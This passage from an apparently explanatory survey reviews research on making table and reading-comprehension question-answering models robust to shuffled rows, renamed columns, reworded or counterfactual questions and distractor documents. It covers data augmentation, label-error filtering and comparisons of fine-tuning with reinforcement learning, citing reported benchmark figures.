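With four versions of each table, the accuracy gap between original and shuffled tables almost disappeared, and this time accuracy on the original tables did not fall. But shuffling still switched 8.1% of predictions between right and wrong, about half in each direction, so the model still depended on order. Sixteen versions made the predictions only slightly steadier and lowered accuracy on both original and shuffled tables. Yang and colleagues suspect that so many row and column numbers for the same table confuse the model.

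TableFormer takes about 20% longer to train, and it cannot answer questions about a table's order, such as which item is listed first. Yang and colleagues found four such questions among 1,800 SQA questions. Removing the order information barely reduced ordinary accuracy. TableFormer scored 61.9% on development data, compared with 62.2% for a version that kept the row numbers, column numbers and word positions alongside the 13 relations.

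The remedy is harder to apply to a large language model, which normally reads a table as text. *RoTA* gives a frozen model (one whose parameters stay fixed) summaries of the table's cells, rows and columns, but the model also receives the table as text. Shuffling the rows in only the text version lowered accuracy on StructQA, a set of questions about table structure, from 65.4% to 60.1%. An earlier method with a single summary lost about the same, 5.1 points. Developers can also shuffle the tables in a language model's training data, as *Table-GPT* (2023) does to try to make the model less sensitive to order.

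Neither remedy helps much when the layout changes more drastically. In *FREB-TQA*, Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2024) transposed tables, so that rows became columns, and asked questions whose answer is a single cell. TAPEX lost 55.4 points, and after further training on transposed tables it still lost 43.1. TAPAS and OmniTab, a relative of TAPEX, also closed only about a quarter of the gap, and some of that narrowing may come from lower accuracy on unaltered tables. GPT-3.5 lost 17.3 points without such training, and Zhou and colleagues assume this is because it had seen a greater variety of tables. Transposing would change TableFormer's relations, because it changes which cells share a row.

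### Renamed and added columns in text-to-SQL

Header names matter even more in text-to-SQL systems, which translate a question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Many of these systems receive only the column names, not the cells. Pi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models Against Natural and Realistic Adversarial Table Perturbation*, had five annotators rename columns and add misleading ones by hand. The resulting benchmark, ADVETA, took 253 hours of work.

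Their example is a table of students with the request "List names and citizenships of students who achieved top 3 scores." When the annotators rename "Citizenship" to "Nationality", the system leaves that column out of its query. When they add columns for the instructor's name and the grade, it also returns the instructors and sorts by grade.

Across seven systems and five datasets, ADVETA's column renaming reduced the share of exactly correct queries by an average of 53.1% relative to its original level, and adding columns reduced it by 25.6%. On WikiSQL, SQLova fell from 81.6% to 27.2% after renaming. TAPEX lost only 5.9 points on WTQ when ROBUT's annotators replaced headers with synonyms, but ADVETA's test is more severe because it renames every column that the correct query mentions. SQLova also does not use the table's cells. CESQL, a competing system that does, lost 32.1 points, compared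 with 54.4 for SQLova.

Pi and colleagues traced much of the damage to word matching. They tested a system called ETA on Spider, a harder dataset whose questions may need several tables. When they told ETA which columns each question referred to, its score rose from 39.9% to 71.3% with added columns and from 27.6% to 55.7% with renamed ones. Even with this help, ETA often chose names that resembled words in the question, the same shortcut that distractors exploit in passages.

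To write training copies, Pi and colleagues search for new column names in four steps:

1. **Find related tables.** A search program retrieves the 100 closest matches from 600,000 web tables.
2. **Rank their columns.** The 20 names most similar to the original column go forward, along with synonyms from a dictionary.
3. **Test the meaning.** A model for natural language inference scores, from 0 to 1, whether each name implies the other.
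4. **Sort the names.** If both scores are at least 0.65, the name can replace the original. If both are at most 0.45, it can go into the table as an additional column. Anything else is unused.

For "semester" in a table of students, "school term" scores 0.94 and 0.71, so it is used as a replacement. "Age" scores 0.05 and 0.21, so it is added as a new column. "Season" scores 0.35 and 0.55 and is used for neither, because it is too close to "semester" to be added and too different to replace it.

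Each training question then appears with its original table, a renamed version and a version with added columns. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct queries before and after this training.

| Dataset and system | Original columns | Renamed columns | Added columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL, SQLova | 81.6 → 81.2 | 27.2 → 69.2 | 66.2 → 79.9 |
| WTQ, SQUALL | 44.1 → 44.1 | 22.8 → 41.8 | 32.9 → 44.6 |
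| Spider, ETA | 70.8 → 69.8 | 27.6 → 35.8 | 39.9 → 50.6 |

These gains are much larger than those on ROBUT, and clean accuracy was barely reduced. The systems recovered 89% of the loss from renaming on WTQ and 77% on WikiSQL, but only 19% on Spider. Pi and colleagues attribute the difference to subject matter, which overlaps between training and test much less in Spider than in the other two datasets. If so, much of the gain comes from learning synonyms, which help little with databases on new subjects.

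The test for added columns has a weakness similar to ROBUT's, because the annotators chose from lists of 20 candidates produced by the augmentation method. Pi and colleagues consider the overlap negligible because the pool of tables is so large. The renaming test has no connection to the method, since the annotators thought of the new names themselves.

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Pi and colleagues also tested a kind of change absent from training. After training ETA on altered tables, they tested it on Spider questions in which synonyms replaced the words that refer to columns. It scored 60.4%, compared with 50.6% without augmentation. The benefit carried over to a new kind of change, but a closely related one, because renaming a column and rewording a question both break the same match between question and header.

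A defence against reworded questions, by contrast, did not help ETA with altered tables. Gan, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (2021), added synonyms to the column names in the model's input, which worked better for them than adversarial training. When Pi and colleagues applied this defence to ETA, the model scored 27.3% on renamed columns and 35.3% on added ones, no better than with no defence.

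### Rewritten questions that raise clean accuracy

Zhu, Zhou and Xia (2020), in *Generating Semantically Valid Adversarial Questions for TableQA*, rewrote the questions and kept the tables unchanged. Their network, SAGE, generates a new question from the correct SQL query for a WikiSQL question. It is trained with a combined loss that rewards fluency, closeness in meaning to the original question, and wrong answers from SQLova. Placeholders stand in for names and values so that the rewriting preserves them.

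They trained a smaller version of SQLova on the roughly 56,000 original questions plus an equal number from SAGE. On the unaltered test set, the share of correct answers rose from 84.5% to 85.5%. They also attacked the system before and after this training and measured the flip rate, the share of altered questions that led it to a wrong query. Besides SAGE, they used two attacks that change a single word. Three native speakers had judged whether 100 questions from each attack kept their original meaning.

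| Attack | Questions that kept their meaning | Flip rate before | Flip rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with any other | 20.3% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| Replace a word with one of its ten nearest neighbours | 64.0% | 27.4% | 25.3% |
| SAGE | 78.7% | 16.6% | 10.3% |

The training helped mainly against questions generated by SAGE, the type used in training. The unchanged flip rate in the first row is little evidence about robustness, because four in five of those questions no longer meant the same thing. One of them reads "the sum of wins downs 1999". The second row is better evidence, and it shows an improvement of only 2 points. Even the gain against SAGE depended on how closely the system being trained matched the one that the training questions were meant to fool. When Zhu and colleagues trained the same system on questions that SAGE had generated to fool a larger version of SQLova,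 its flip rate under SAGE's attack fell only to 14.2%.

### Why clean accuracy rises in some studies and falls in others

Altered copies give a model more training data, which helps most when it has had too little. Training on shuffled copies raised TAPAS's score on the original SQA tables by 4 points, but this was the smaller version, without the extra pretraining that raises its score to 67.5%, and SQA has only 6,066 question sequences. SAGE's copies also resemble ordinary questions. The native speakers ranked them only a little below the originals for fluency, and the wording in the WikiSQL test set varies widely, so training on new wordings is useful there. Abbreviated headers are probably less common in unaltered tables.

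A model that stops using a shortcut loses the points it gained from that shortcut on the original test. For example, a model that stops favouring the first and last rows should do slightly worse on unshuffled WTQ tables. This effect alone can't explain the 2 points that TAPEX and TAPAS lost, because training on shuffled tables raised clean accuracy on SQA, whose questions derive from WTQ.

The best-controlled evidence concerns errors in the altered copies. A method that often mistakes "profits" for "sales" teaches a model to query the wrong column. RTA and LETA covered the same kinds of change with the same models, yet TAPEX lost 3.7 points of clean accuracy with RTA and 2.0 with LETA. RTA was also less effective on most altered tests, so its extra loss did not come from removing more shortcuts. Pi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared their method with a simpler one that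 picks new names by word similarity alone. The simpler method lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on Spider and 0.7 on WTQ, while theirs lowered it by 1.0 on Spider and not at all on WTQ.

Errors do not always lower clean accuracy, though, which rose with SAGE even though about a fifth of its questions had changed in meaning. Half of SAGE's training set was unaltered, compared with a third in Pi and colleagues' experiments. Zhao and colleagues do not give the size of their augmented sets, but they ran three rounds of generation for many kinds of change, so the originals may have been a small minority. They also trained on all the changes at once, so a single kind, such as the poorly rated split columns, could have caused their 2-point loss, and a developer could leave that kind out.

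## Training on changes that alter the answer

Shuffling rows or adding a distractor leaves the correct answer the same, so a model can cope with these edits by ignoring them. If an edit changes the correct answer, a model that gives the same answer before and after it must be wrong at least once.

### Pairs with different answers

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, paid workers to make small changes to yes/no questions from BoolQ. Two of their questions about a television series share a passage:

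- "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" (No)
- "Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons?" (Yes)

Suppose one question in a pair has the answer "yes" and the other "no", and a model uses only their shared topic, so it gives "yes" the same probability p for both. Its average loss on the pair is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = ½, where it equals 0.69, and the model can only do better by using the words that differ between the questions. If both answers were "no", its loss could fall to zero.

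A pair of tables works the same way. In an example from *Hypothetical Training for Robust Machine Reading Comprehension of Tabular Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the question is "In which year was the net profit larger?"

| | 2019, original | 2019, edited | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $34,298 | $38,298 | $37,566 |
| Cost | $4,550 | $4,550 | $6,240 |
| Net profit | $29,748 | $33,748 | $31,326 |

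The answer is 2018 for the original table and 2019 for the edited one, so a model that always picks the same column gets one of them wrong.

The edit determines which shortcut a pair penalises. If an editor replaces a name throughout a passage, the sentence that best matches the question still contains the answer, so a word-matching model gets both versions right. But the pair penalises a model that remembers the original answer from pretraining. Training on edited pairs can also make a model give less weight to useful clues that the editor left unchanged, as Joshi and He showed with a linear model.

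### Retrieve, generate, filter

Writing answer-changing questions by program is hard because many plausible edits produce a question with no answer, such as who captained a football club in 2050. Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, avoid this by starting from a different answer and writing a question to fit it. Their originals come from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches answered from Wikipedia. The method has four steps:

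1. Retrieve near misses. REALM, a system that finds Wikipedia passages and picks an answer from each, searches for the original question. The method keeps passages whose answer is wrong. For "who is the captain of richmond football club", the correct answer is Trent Cotchin, and the near misses include Jeff Hogg, an earlier captain.
2. Generate questions. A T5 language model reads the new passage with the near miss marked and writes 15 questions that it should answer. One is "Who captained the team in 1994".
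3. Filter out errors. Six reading models answer each new question, which stays only if at least five of them give the intended answer.
4. Filter for closeness. For each original, the method keeps the new question that differs from it by the fewest words.

This gives one new example for each of about 90,000 originals. The passage, question and answer all change, so these pairs are less closely matched than the two above.

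Paranjape and colleagues trained T5 reading models on the original examples, with and without the new ones. They also tried two simpler ways of producing questions, one using a different answer found in the original passage and the other using one from a random Wikipedia passage. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent.

| Test | Originals only | With same-passage questions | With random-passage questions | With retrieve-generate-filter |
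|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70.9 | 70.8 | 71.1 | 70.2 |
| SQuAD | 80.3 | 67.7 | 74.3 | 79.9 |
| TriviaQA | 13.7 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 15.4 |
| HotpotQA (combines several articles) | 50.6 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 53.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 35.9 | 30.6 | 32.6 | 42.9 |
| AdversarialQA (written to fool models) | 27.0 | 19.4 | 23.3 | 28.9 |
| AmbigQA (clarified versions of ambiguous questions) | 46.8 | 42.0 | 42.5 | 46.8 |

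Retrieve-generate-filter raised the BioASQ score by 7 points and three others by 2 to 3. It made no difference on AmbigQA and slightly lowered the scores on SQuAD and Natural Questions. Most of these scores come from single training runs, and scores vary by about half a point between runs. Both simpler sources lowered every score outside Natural Questions, so the method's lead over them is much larger than its gain over no augmentation. Knowledge passed on from the six filtering models does not fully explain the gain, because a majority vote among those models beat a single model by at most 1 point.

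Gains were more consistent when the system received only the question and had to find a passage itself. Exact match rose from 37.7% to 39.1% on Natural Questions, from 22.4% to 27.0% on AmbigQA and from 26.8% to 32.3% on TriviaQA. Questions from random passages also raised the TriviaQA score, to 29.9%, so about half of that gain may come from having more questions.

### Consistency between neighbouring questions

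If the pairs teach a model to notice small differences, it should do better on pairs of similar questions. Paranjape and colleagues measured how often a model that answered one question in a pair correctly also answered the other correctly. This measure resembles robustness accuracy, except that the two questions have different correct answers.

They built two of their test sets with retrieve-generate-filter itself and removed errors by hand. In one, the new question asks the same thing about a different subject, such as the captain of Richmond's reserve team. In the other, it asks something different about the same subject, such as who wears number 9 for Richmond. The remaining sets use questions written by people. One is a contrast set from Quoref, a dataset that requires working out whom or what a phrase refers to. A contrast set is made by editing test questions slightly so that the answer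 changes. The table gives consistency in per cent and includes models trained on only one kind of change.

| Test pairs | Originals only | With all kinds of change | With new subjects only | With new relations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, new subject | 64.7 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 73.3 |
| Generated, new relation | 52.9 | 66.1 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| AdversarialQA | 63.2 | 64.5 | 58.8 | 63.6 |
| AmbigQA | 51.7 | 55.9 | 56.9 | 49.2 |
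| Quoref contrast set | 44.9 | 48.9 | 40.5 | 43.1 |

Training on all the changes raised consistency by 12 to 13 points on generated pairs, the type used in training, and by 1 to 4 points on pairs written by people. Paranjape and colleagues describe the gains on pairs written by people as 5 to 7 points, which doesn't match their own scores.

They also conclude that training on one kind of change does not harm performance on the other, unlike in Joshi and He's experiments on natural language inference. That is true of the generated pairs, but on the pairs written by people, training on a single kind lowered consistency in four of six comparisons. The single-kind training sets were smaller, with 52,000 added examples instead of 90,000, but the model with no added examples did better in those four cases. Variety in the kinds of change seems to matter here, as variety did for distractors.

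### Altered examples against new ones

Time spent altering questions could instead be spent writing new ones. To compare the two, Khashabi and colleagues had workers change up to four words of a BoolQ question to flip its answer. This produced about 17,000 questions, grouped around 4,000 originals. The workers used RoBERTa's confidence as a guide to writing harder questions, but the model did not have to answer them wrongly.

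Suppose a new question costs 1 unit, an altered one costs r, and each group holds one original and three altered versions. A budget of b then buys b/(1 + 3r) groups. With a budget of 1,500 units, which would otherwise buy 1,500 new questions, the choices are:

| Cost of an altered question | Originals | Altered versions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 1,125 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 536 | 1,607 | 2,143 |
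| 0.33 | 754 | 2,261 | 3,015 |

An altered question was about as useful as a new one when both cost the same. With the total fixed at 3,700 questions, the size of the groups made no clear difference on two of three tests. Altered questions were the better purchase when each cost at most 0.6 times as much as a new one, because the same money bought more of them. At that price, Khashabi and colleagues report a 9% advantage on questions altered by experts and 4.5% on yes/no questions from MultiRC, another reading dataset, although the caption of their chart gives 3% to 5%. They estimate the actual ratio at 0.33, based on $0.20 for an altered question and an assumed $0.60 for a new one.

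Their results with full training sets show why the originals still matter. The altered set had 9,727 training questions, about as many as BoolQ has. The scores are RoBERTa's accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Trained on BoolQ | Trained on the altered set | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 78.6 | 85.5 |
| Questions altered by workers | 68.7 | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| Questions altered by experts | 71.1 | 69.3 | 76.4 |
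| MultiRC | 70.3 | 76.5 | 78.8 |

Training on the altered set alone lowered accuracy on BoolQ by 7.5 points and did not help with the experts' changes. Training on both sets gave the best score on every test except BoolQ, where it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. But it used about twice as much data, and these results don't separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of the alterations. The expert and MultiRC tests are small, with 339 and 260 questions.

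Paranjape and colleagues found a similar tie with machine-written examples. On BioASQ, a model trained on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated questions scored an F1 of 44.6%, compared with 45.9% for training on 2,000 real questions and 42.9% for training on 1,000 real questions. The mixture scored a point higher than the 2,000 real questions on exact match.

*COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) also keeps the number of examples fixed. It trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher on 16 to 256 examples. The baseline uses only original examples, while the method uses half as many originals plus an altered copy of each, in which GPT-4o-mini has replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same type, such as a different date. Average F1 over five datasets rose from 66.4% to 69.3% for a T5 student and from 66.2% to 67.7% for a Qwen2.5 student. On three datasets from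 other sources, the gains were 1.2 points for T5 and 0.7 for Qwen2.5, but the Qwen2.5 student lost 0.8 points when it had only 16 examples.

These gains may have more to do with the originals than with the altered copies. Both the method and the baseline use the originals on which the teacher was least certain, and Kehelella and Dutta show that such examples make poor training data. In a separate test with 100 originals, the least certain third gave an F1 of 66%, while the rest gave 72% to 73%. Choosing easier originals therefore helped at least twice as much as adding altered copies. The baseline T5 student got worse as its training set grew, from 61.9% exact match with 16 examples to 55.6% with 256. Replacing half of these examples with almost any sound examples might have helped, and the comparison does not include easier originals.

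### "What if" questions in place of edited tables

Altering tables takes more work than altering questions because the cells depend on one another. In the net profit example, changing the revenue for 2019 also means changing the profit. One of Li and colleagues' examples has columns for growth rates and averages, so it needs five further corrections. The researchers leave the table alone and put the change in the question, asking which year's profit would be larger if revenue for 2019 had been $38,298. In a trial with four students, writing such a question took 46% of the time needed to edit a table consistently.

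Li and colleagues worked with TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and the accompanying text, where the answers are often in the first column. Their model, TAGOP, had an F1 of 74.9% on a validation set that mixed ordinary and "what if" questions, and 40.0% on 921 questions whose tables they had edited to change the answer. They attribute the drop to losing shortcuts such as choosing the first column, but the edits do not isolate that shortcut. In one of their examples, the correct answer moves from the second column to the first, where a model using the shortcut would find it. The two sets also contain different kinds of question.

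The training method uses three versions of a question about the same table:

- The ordinary question, with the answer 2018.
- A "what if" question with revenue of $30,000, which leaves the answer at 2018.
- A "what if" question with revenue of $38,298, which changes the answer to 2019.

TAGOP turns each question and table into a long list of numbers, its representation. Let d be the difference between the representations of the two "what if" questions, pointing from the one with the answer 2018 to the one with the answer 2019. Let g be the gradient of the model's score for 2019, the direction in which that score rises fastest, taken at the ordinary question. The method adds this term to the loss:

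1 − cos(g, d)

The term is 0 when g and d point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. For small changes, moving from one "what if" question to the other raises the score for 2019 by about g · d, so aligning the two directions makes the model respond to the change in revenue. Using g · d itself gave a lower F1 on edited tables (43.6% instead of 46.0%), probably because the network can increase the product by making g longer without changing its direction. A second term does the same in reverse, from 2019 back to 2018.

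Li and colleagues compared this with plain augmentation, which adds the "what if" questions to the training set without the extra terms. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. MultiHiertt is another set of questions about financial tables and text.

| Training | Mixed validation set | Edited tables | MultiHiertt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 74.9 | 40.0 | 12.8 |
| Plus "what if" questions that change the answer | 78.9 | 42.0 | 13.7 |
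| Plus 709 that keep the answer | 79.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 |
| Plus the gradient terms | 79.2 | 46.0 | 18.5 |

The full method recovered 6.0 of the 34.9 points lost between the two tests, or 17%, while plain augmentation recovered at most 3.4. The training tables were unedited, so the gain carried over from changes described in a question to changes in the table itself. Accuracy fell for every model tested when Li and colleagues wrote the most frequent answers, 2017 to 2019, as words, which suggests that the models still favoured those years.

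Plain augmentation with properly edited tables might work as well, but the evidence is very limited. TAGOP scored 42.0% after fine-tuning on 16 edited tables with a method that compares examples with different answers, and 41.3% with 16 pairs of "what if" questions and the gradient terms. Li and colleagues did not have the resources for a larger comparison.

### Wrong answers in the altered data

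Every edit that changes the answer needs a new label, and that label can be wrong. One of Paranjape and colleagues' passages describes the actress Ruth McDevitt, who played the mother in the sitcom *Mister Peepers*. It also names Ann Sheridan, who appeared with her in a different series. With Sheridan marked as the answer, the question generator produced "who played the mother on mr peepers?", so the training set labelled Sheridan as the answer when the correct answer was McDevitt.

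Paranjape and colleagues checked 300 generated examples by hand and found errors in 29.8% before filtering and 25.3% after. The filter, a vote among six models, removed only about 5% of the examples, so it could have caught at most about one error in six. All six models were trained on Natural Questions and differed only in their random seeds, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

Paranjape and colleagues did not train a model on unfiltered data, so this filter's effect on accuracy is unknown. Error rates alone do not explain their results, because the same-passage questions had fewer errors after filtering (20.7%) but did the most harm. Errors may still limit how much generated data is useful. The HotpotQA score was 53.4% with one generated example per original and 51.8% with four. They suggest that the growing share of wrong labels and the generator's preference for common types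 of question both contributed to the drop.

Larger language models make fewer mistakes when generating these examples. Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATfOOD*, prompted several models to write a new question and answer for a retrieved passage. They discarded questions that the passage did not seem to answer, then restored any for which at least two of three reading models agreed with the generated answer. In samples of 50, fewer than 5% of the examples from LLaMA and Flan-UL2 were wrong, compared with about 20% of those from retrieve-generate-filter. Adding such examples to SQuAD improved RoBERTa's out-of-distribution scores, and the gains tended to be larger when the questions were more varied. However, the retrieve-generate-filter questions were the least varied and also contained more errors than those from LLaMA or Flan-UL2, so variety may not fully explain the difference in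 gains.

The check in *COFFEQA* asks whether the teacher model gives the new answer and whether it needs the edited passage to do so. If Q is the question, C′ the edited passage and A′ the new answer, the score is

[L(A′ | Q, C′) / L(A′ | Q)] / (F1 + δ)

where L is the teacher's loss on the new answer with or without the passage, F1 compares the teacher's own answer with A′, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Lower is better, and Kehelella and Dutta accept scores up to 0.3. If the passage cuts the loss to a fifth and the teacher answers correctly, the score is about 0.2 and the example stays. If the teacher's answer only half matches, the score is about 0.4 and the example goes.

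Gains were generally larger with this check, most clearly with 32 to 128 training examples. On TriviaQA, the gain nearly disappeared at a limit of 0.1 and shrank gradually as the limit rose above 0.3. The check also depends on the teacher answering from the passage. The Qwen2.5 teacher scored 73.5% exact match on original TriviaQA passages but only 31.5% on edited ones, so it may reject many sound examples because it answers from memory.

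People are slower but can catch errors that models share. For the altered BoolQ questions, three workers first answered each question while seeing the rest of its group. Workers then answered each question alone, since some might make sense only beside the original. Khashabi and colleagues dropped questions that had no clear majority answer or could not be answered from the passage. Other people then scored 89.4% on the altered questions, close to the 89.0% reported for BoolQ, so the changes had not made the labels noticeably less reliable.

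Editing a table can make it contradict itself even when the new label follows from the edited cell. Li and colleagues added 220 tables to the training data in which they had changed one number without updating the totals that depended on it. On the edited-table test, TAGOP's F1 fell from 38.5% to 31.1% on questions that compare sums and from 40.2% to 37.3% on the rest. They did not try adding 220 consistent tables instead, so some of the loss could come from adding edited tables of any kind. Their test tables also had only one changed number each, although two students who checked 70 of them judged about nine in ten to be consistent.

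### Counterfactual tables in 2026

*Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TKFQA, a dataset that combines altered tables and passages with altered knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. In one example, the table lists London as the capital of France, and the passage about London places it in the United States. Answering a question requires following such a chain through all three sources, so a model that relies on what it remembers about London gets the answer wrong.

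Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 49.3% of the test questions correctly. After training on 8,106 questions of this kind, it answered 87.8% to 87.9% correctly with two existing training methods and 90.7% with Chu and colleagues' own, which changes how the model attends to the three sources. Almost all of the gain came from training on the altered data. The best of 14 larger and smaller models that had not trained on it averaged 85.2%. But the test questions came from the same construction process as the training questions, and Chu and colleagues did not test the trained models on ordinary tables or on other kinds of change. It is therefore unclear whether Qwen3-8B learned to trust the supplied sources over its memory or learned how the chains in this dataset are built.

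*CRAFT* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a counterfactual reasoning framework that involves no training, on altered tables or otherwise. It prompts an existing language model to turn a question into a statement, write a contrasting statement, reason about both using the original table and then choose an answer. Averaged over four models, it scored 82.4% on WTQ, compared with 77.7% for the strongest earlier prompting method. With Llama 3.3 70B, most of the gain came from rewriting the question as a statement, which raised accuracy from 70.1% to 79.9%. Adding the contrasting statement raised it to 81.4%.

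## Post-training experiments with large language models

Post-training is the training a language model receives after it has learned from large amounts of general text. Most models in the earlier experiments selected words or table cells, or wrote a short answer or query. Large language models usually write out their reasoning before answering, so developers can train them on the answer, the reasoning or both. This choice may affect how much a model relies on shortcuts, even when the training data contain no altered passages or tables.

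### Imitating a response or earning a reward

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a given response. If x is the question and source, y is the response and π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to it, training minimises

−Σ log π(y | x)

where the sum runs over all training examples. The response can be just the answer, such as "2004" for the question about Greece's last Olympics. In that case, nothing in the training data tells the model how to find it. The response can also be a reasoning trace, a written series of steps that ends in the answer. Developers usually get traces from a stronger model and keep those that end in the right answer. This check lets through traces that are right for the wrong reason, just as a search for logical forms finds spurious programs.

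In reinforcement learning with a checkable answer, the model writes its own responses, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. The experiments below mostly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or close variants of it. The model answers the same question several times, and each response i gets a reward Rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage is then

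Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers the question about Greece eight times, giving 2004 six times and 1896 twice. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight responses are right, every advantage is 0, so the rewards for this question do not change the model.

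Questions that a shortcut always answers correctly therefore stop contributing to the reward signal, while those it sometimes gets wrong still contribute. Fine-tuning on traces computes its loss over every word of the trace, so it keeps training the model to reproduce the stronger model's wording even on questions the model can already answer.

The reward doesn't distinguish the spurious longest-time method from the correct last-win method on Pasupat and Liang's athletics question, since both earn a reward of 1. Reinforcement learning on unaltered tables can therefore strengthen a shortcut that always works on them. It also can't reward a better method that the model never tries.

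### Reinforcement learning on unaltered tables

In *Reasoning-Table*, Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025) compared these kinds of training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For fine-tuning on answers, they used the full WTQ training set. For fine-tuning on traces, they had stronger models answer each question five times and discarded wrong and repetitive traces, which left 10,446 examples. They also tried reinforcement learning, both alone and after fine-tuning on traces.

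All the training tables were in Markdown, a text format that separates columns with vertical bars. The researchers tested the models on the same questions with the tables in two other formats: comma-separated values (CSV) and the layout of a Python data table. The scores are percentage accuracy on WTQ.

| Training on WTQ | Markdown | CSV | Python layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 59.2 | 58.7 |
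| Fine-tuning on answers | 58.2 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Fine-tuning on traces | 74.9 | 69.4 | 70.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 76.4 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| Traces, then reinforcement learning | 80.1 | 80.5 | 79.0 |

Fine-tuning on answers raised accuracy by 0.9 points in the training format and lowered it in the other two. Fine-tuning on traces raised accuracy in every format, but accuracy still fell by about 5 points when the format changed. With reinforcement learning alone, switching to CSV did not affect accuracy, but switching to the Python layout lowered it by 4.1 points. With fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combined, changing the format lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

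For a test with shuffled tables, Lei and colleagues used models trained on seven table datasets together, which lowered most WTQ scores:

| Training on seven datasets | Original tables | Columns shuffled | Rows shuffled | Both shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 56.8 | 51.6 | 47.3 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 57.2 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 46.4 |
| Fine-tuning on traces | 72.4 | 68.5 | 64.7 | 57.7 |
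| Reinforcement learning | 72.8 | 70.3 | 68.6 | 66.8 |
| Traces, then reinforcement learning | 75.5 | 74.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 |

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on traces gave almost the same accuracy on the original tables, but reinforcement learning scored 9 points higher when both rows and columns were shuffled. Compared with the untrained model, fine-tuning on traces added 15.1 points on original tables and 10.4 on fully shuffled ones, while reinforcement learning added 15.5 and 19.5. Its larger gain on shuffled tables suggests that the model became less dependent on layout as well as better at table questions in general.

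Lei and colleagues describe no shuffled or otherwise altered tables in the training data, so the model gained this robustness without the augmentation defence. After reinforcement learning, it lost 4.2 points when the rows were shuffled, while TAPEX still lost 7.1 after training on shuffled copies with LETA. However, both the models and the tests are very different. ROBUT leaves out questions about row position, and Lei and colleagues don't mention doing so. These questions, about 3% of WTQ, could account for a good part of the 4.2-point loss.

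The stronger models failed on some of the WTQ training questions, so the trace set lacks about a quarter of them, probably including many of the hardest. Some of the difference on shuffled tables between training on traces and training with rewards could therefore come from the choice of questions. Lei and colleagues also did not try reinforcement learning on shuffled copies, which would show whether augmentation still helps a model trained this way.

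The model trained with reinforcement learning also scored highest on two datasets not used in training. On AIT-QA, a set of questions about airline companies' tables, the model scored 86.2% before post-training. Fine-tuning on answers or traces lowered the score to about 62%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.3%. On TableBench, a harder set, the model scored 51.2% before post-training, 32.1% after fine-tuning on answers, 51.8% after fine-tuning on traces and 58.3% after reinforcement learning.

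Lei and colleagues also tried to reward the reasoning itself. The model had to mark the table cells it used, and its total reward, leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting, was

R = R_answer × (1 + 0.2 × R_position)

where R_position is the number of cells that the model and a reference list have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. A right answer with the right cells earns 1.2, a right answer with entirely wrong cells earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing. This is similar to the cell labels that Cho and colleagues used for baseball tables, except that language models supplied most of the labels. The position reward raised WTQ accuracy from 80.4% to 81.0% but slightly lowered accuracy on financial questions, from 79.6% to 79.5%. Lei and colleagues did not test its effect on shuffled tables, where it might matter more.

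Larger general-purpose models have since passed these WTQ scores. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 87.6% on Dutta and colleagues' intact tables when allowed to run code.

### Random and misleading documents

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, put distractors in the training data. Their dataset, NoisyInstruct, starts from a general collection of post-training examples that covers mathematics, coding, science, conversation and safety. Every example has a question and its answer, and some also have a distractor, a hint or both. A hint is a short background text that helps with the question without giving the answer away.

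There are three kinds of distractors. Random documents come from Natural Questions, and random chats from the conversation part of the original collection. Hard distractors are long texts that a language model wrote to be similar in subject to the question but useless for answering it. The researchers used a second round of prompts to remove any that changed or revealed the correct answer.

They tested models on eleven datasets, with and without distractors. Three of these, SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue, involve answering questions from retrieved documents, which makes them the closest to the passage experiments. The hard distractors in these three are misleading documents that the original datasets already contained, so they differ from the distractors used in training. They lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training, from 87.3% to 37.4% on MuSiQue.

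The researchers compared five treatments on three open models:

- no treatment
- a prompt designed for finding information in long inputs
- fine-tuning on NoisyInstruct
- reinforcement learning on NoisyInstruct with a reward for the right answer
- the same with a second reward, called RARE, for copying or paraphrasing the useful information, which a judge model compares with the hint

The table gives simple averages of the scores on the three document datasets, in per cent. "Random" means random documents and "hard" means misleading ones.

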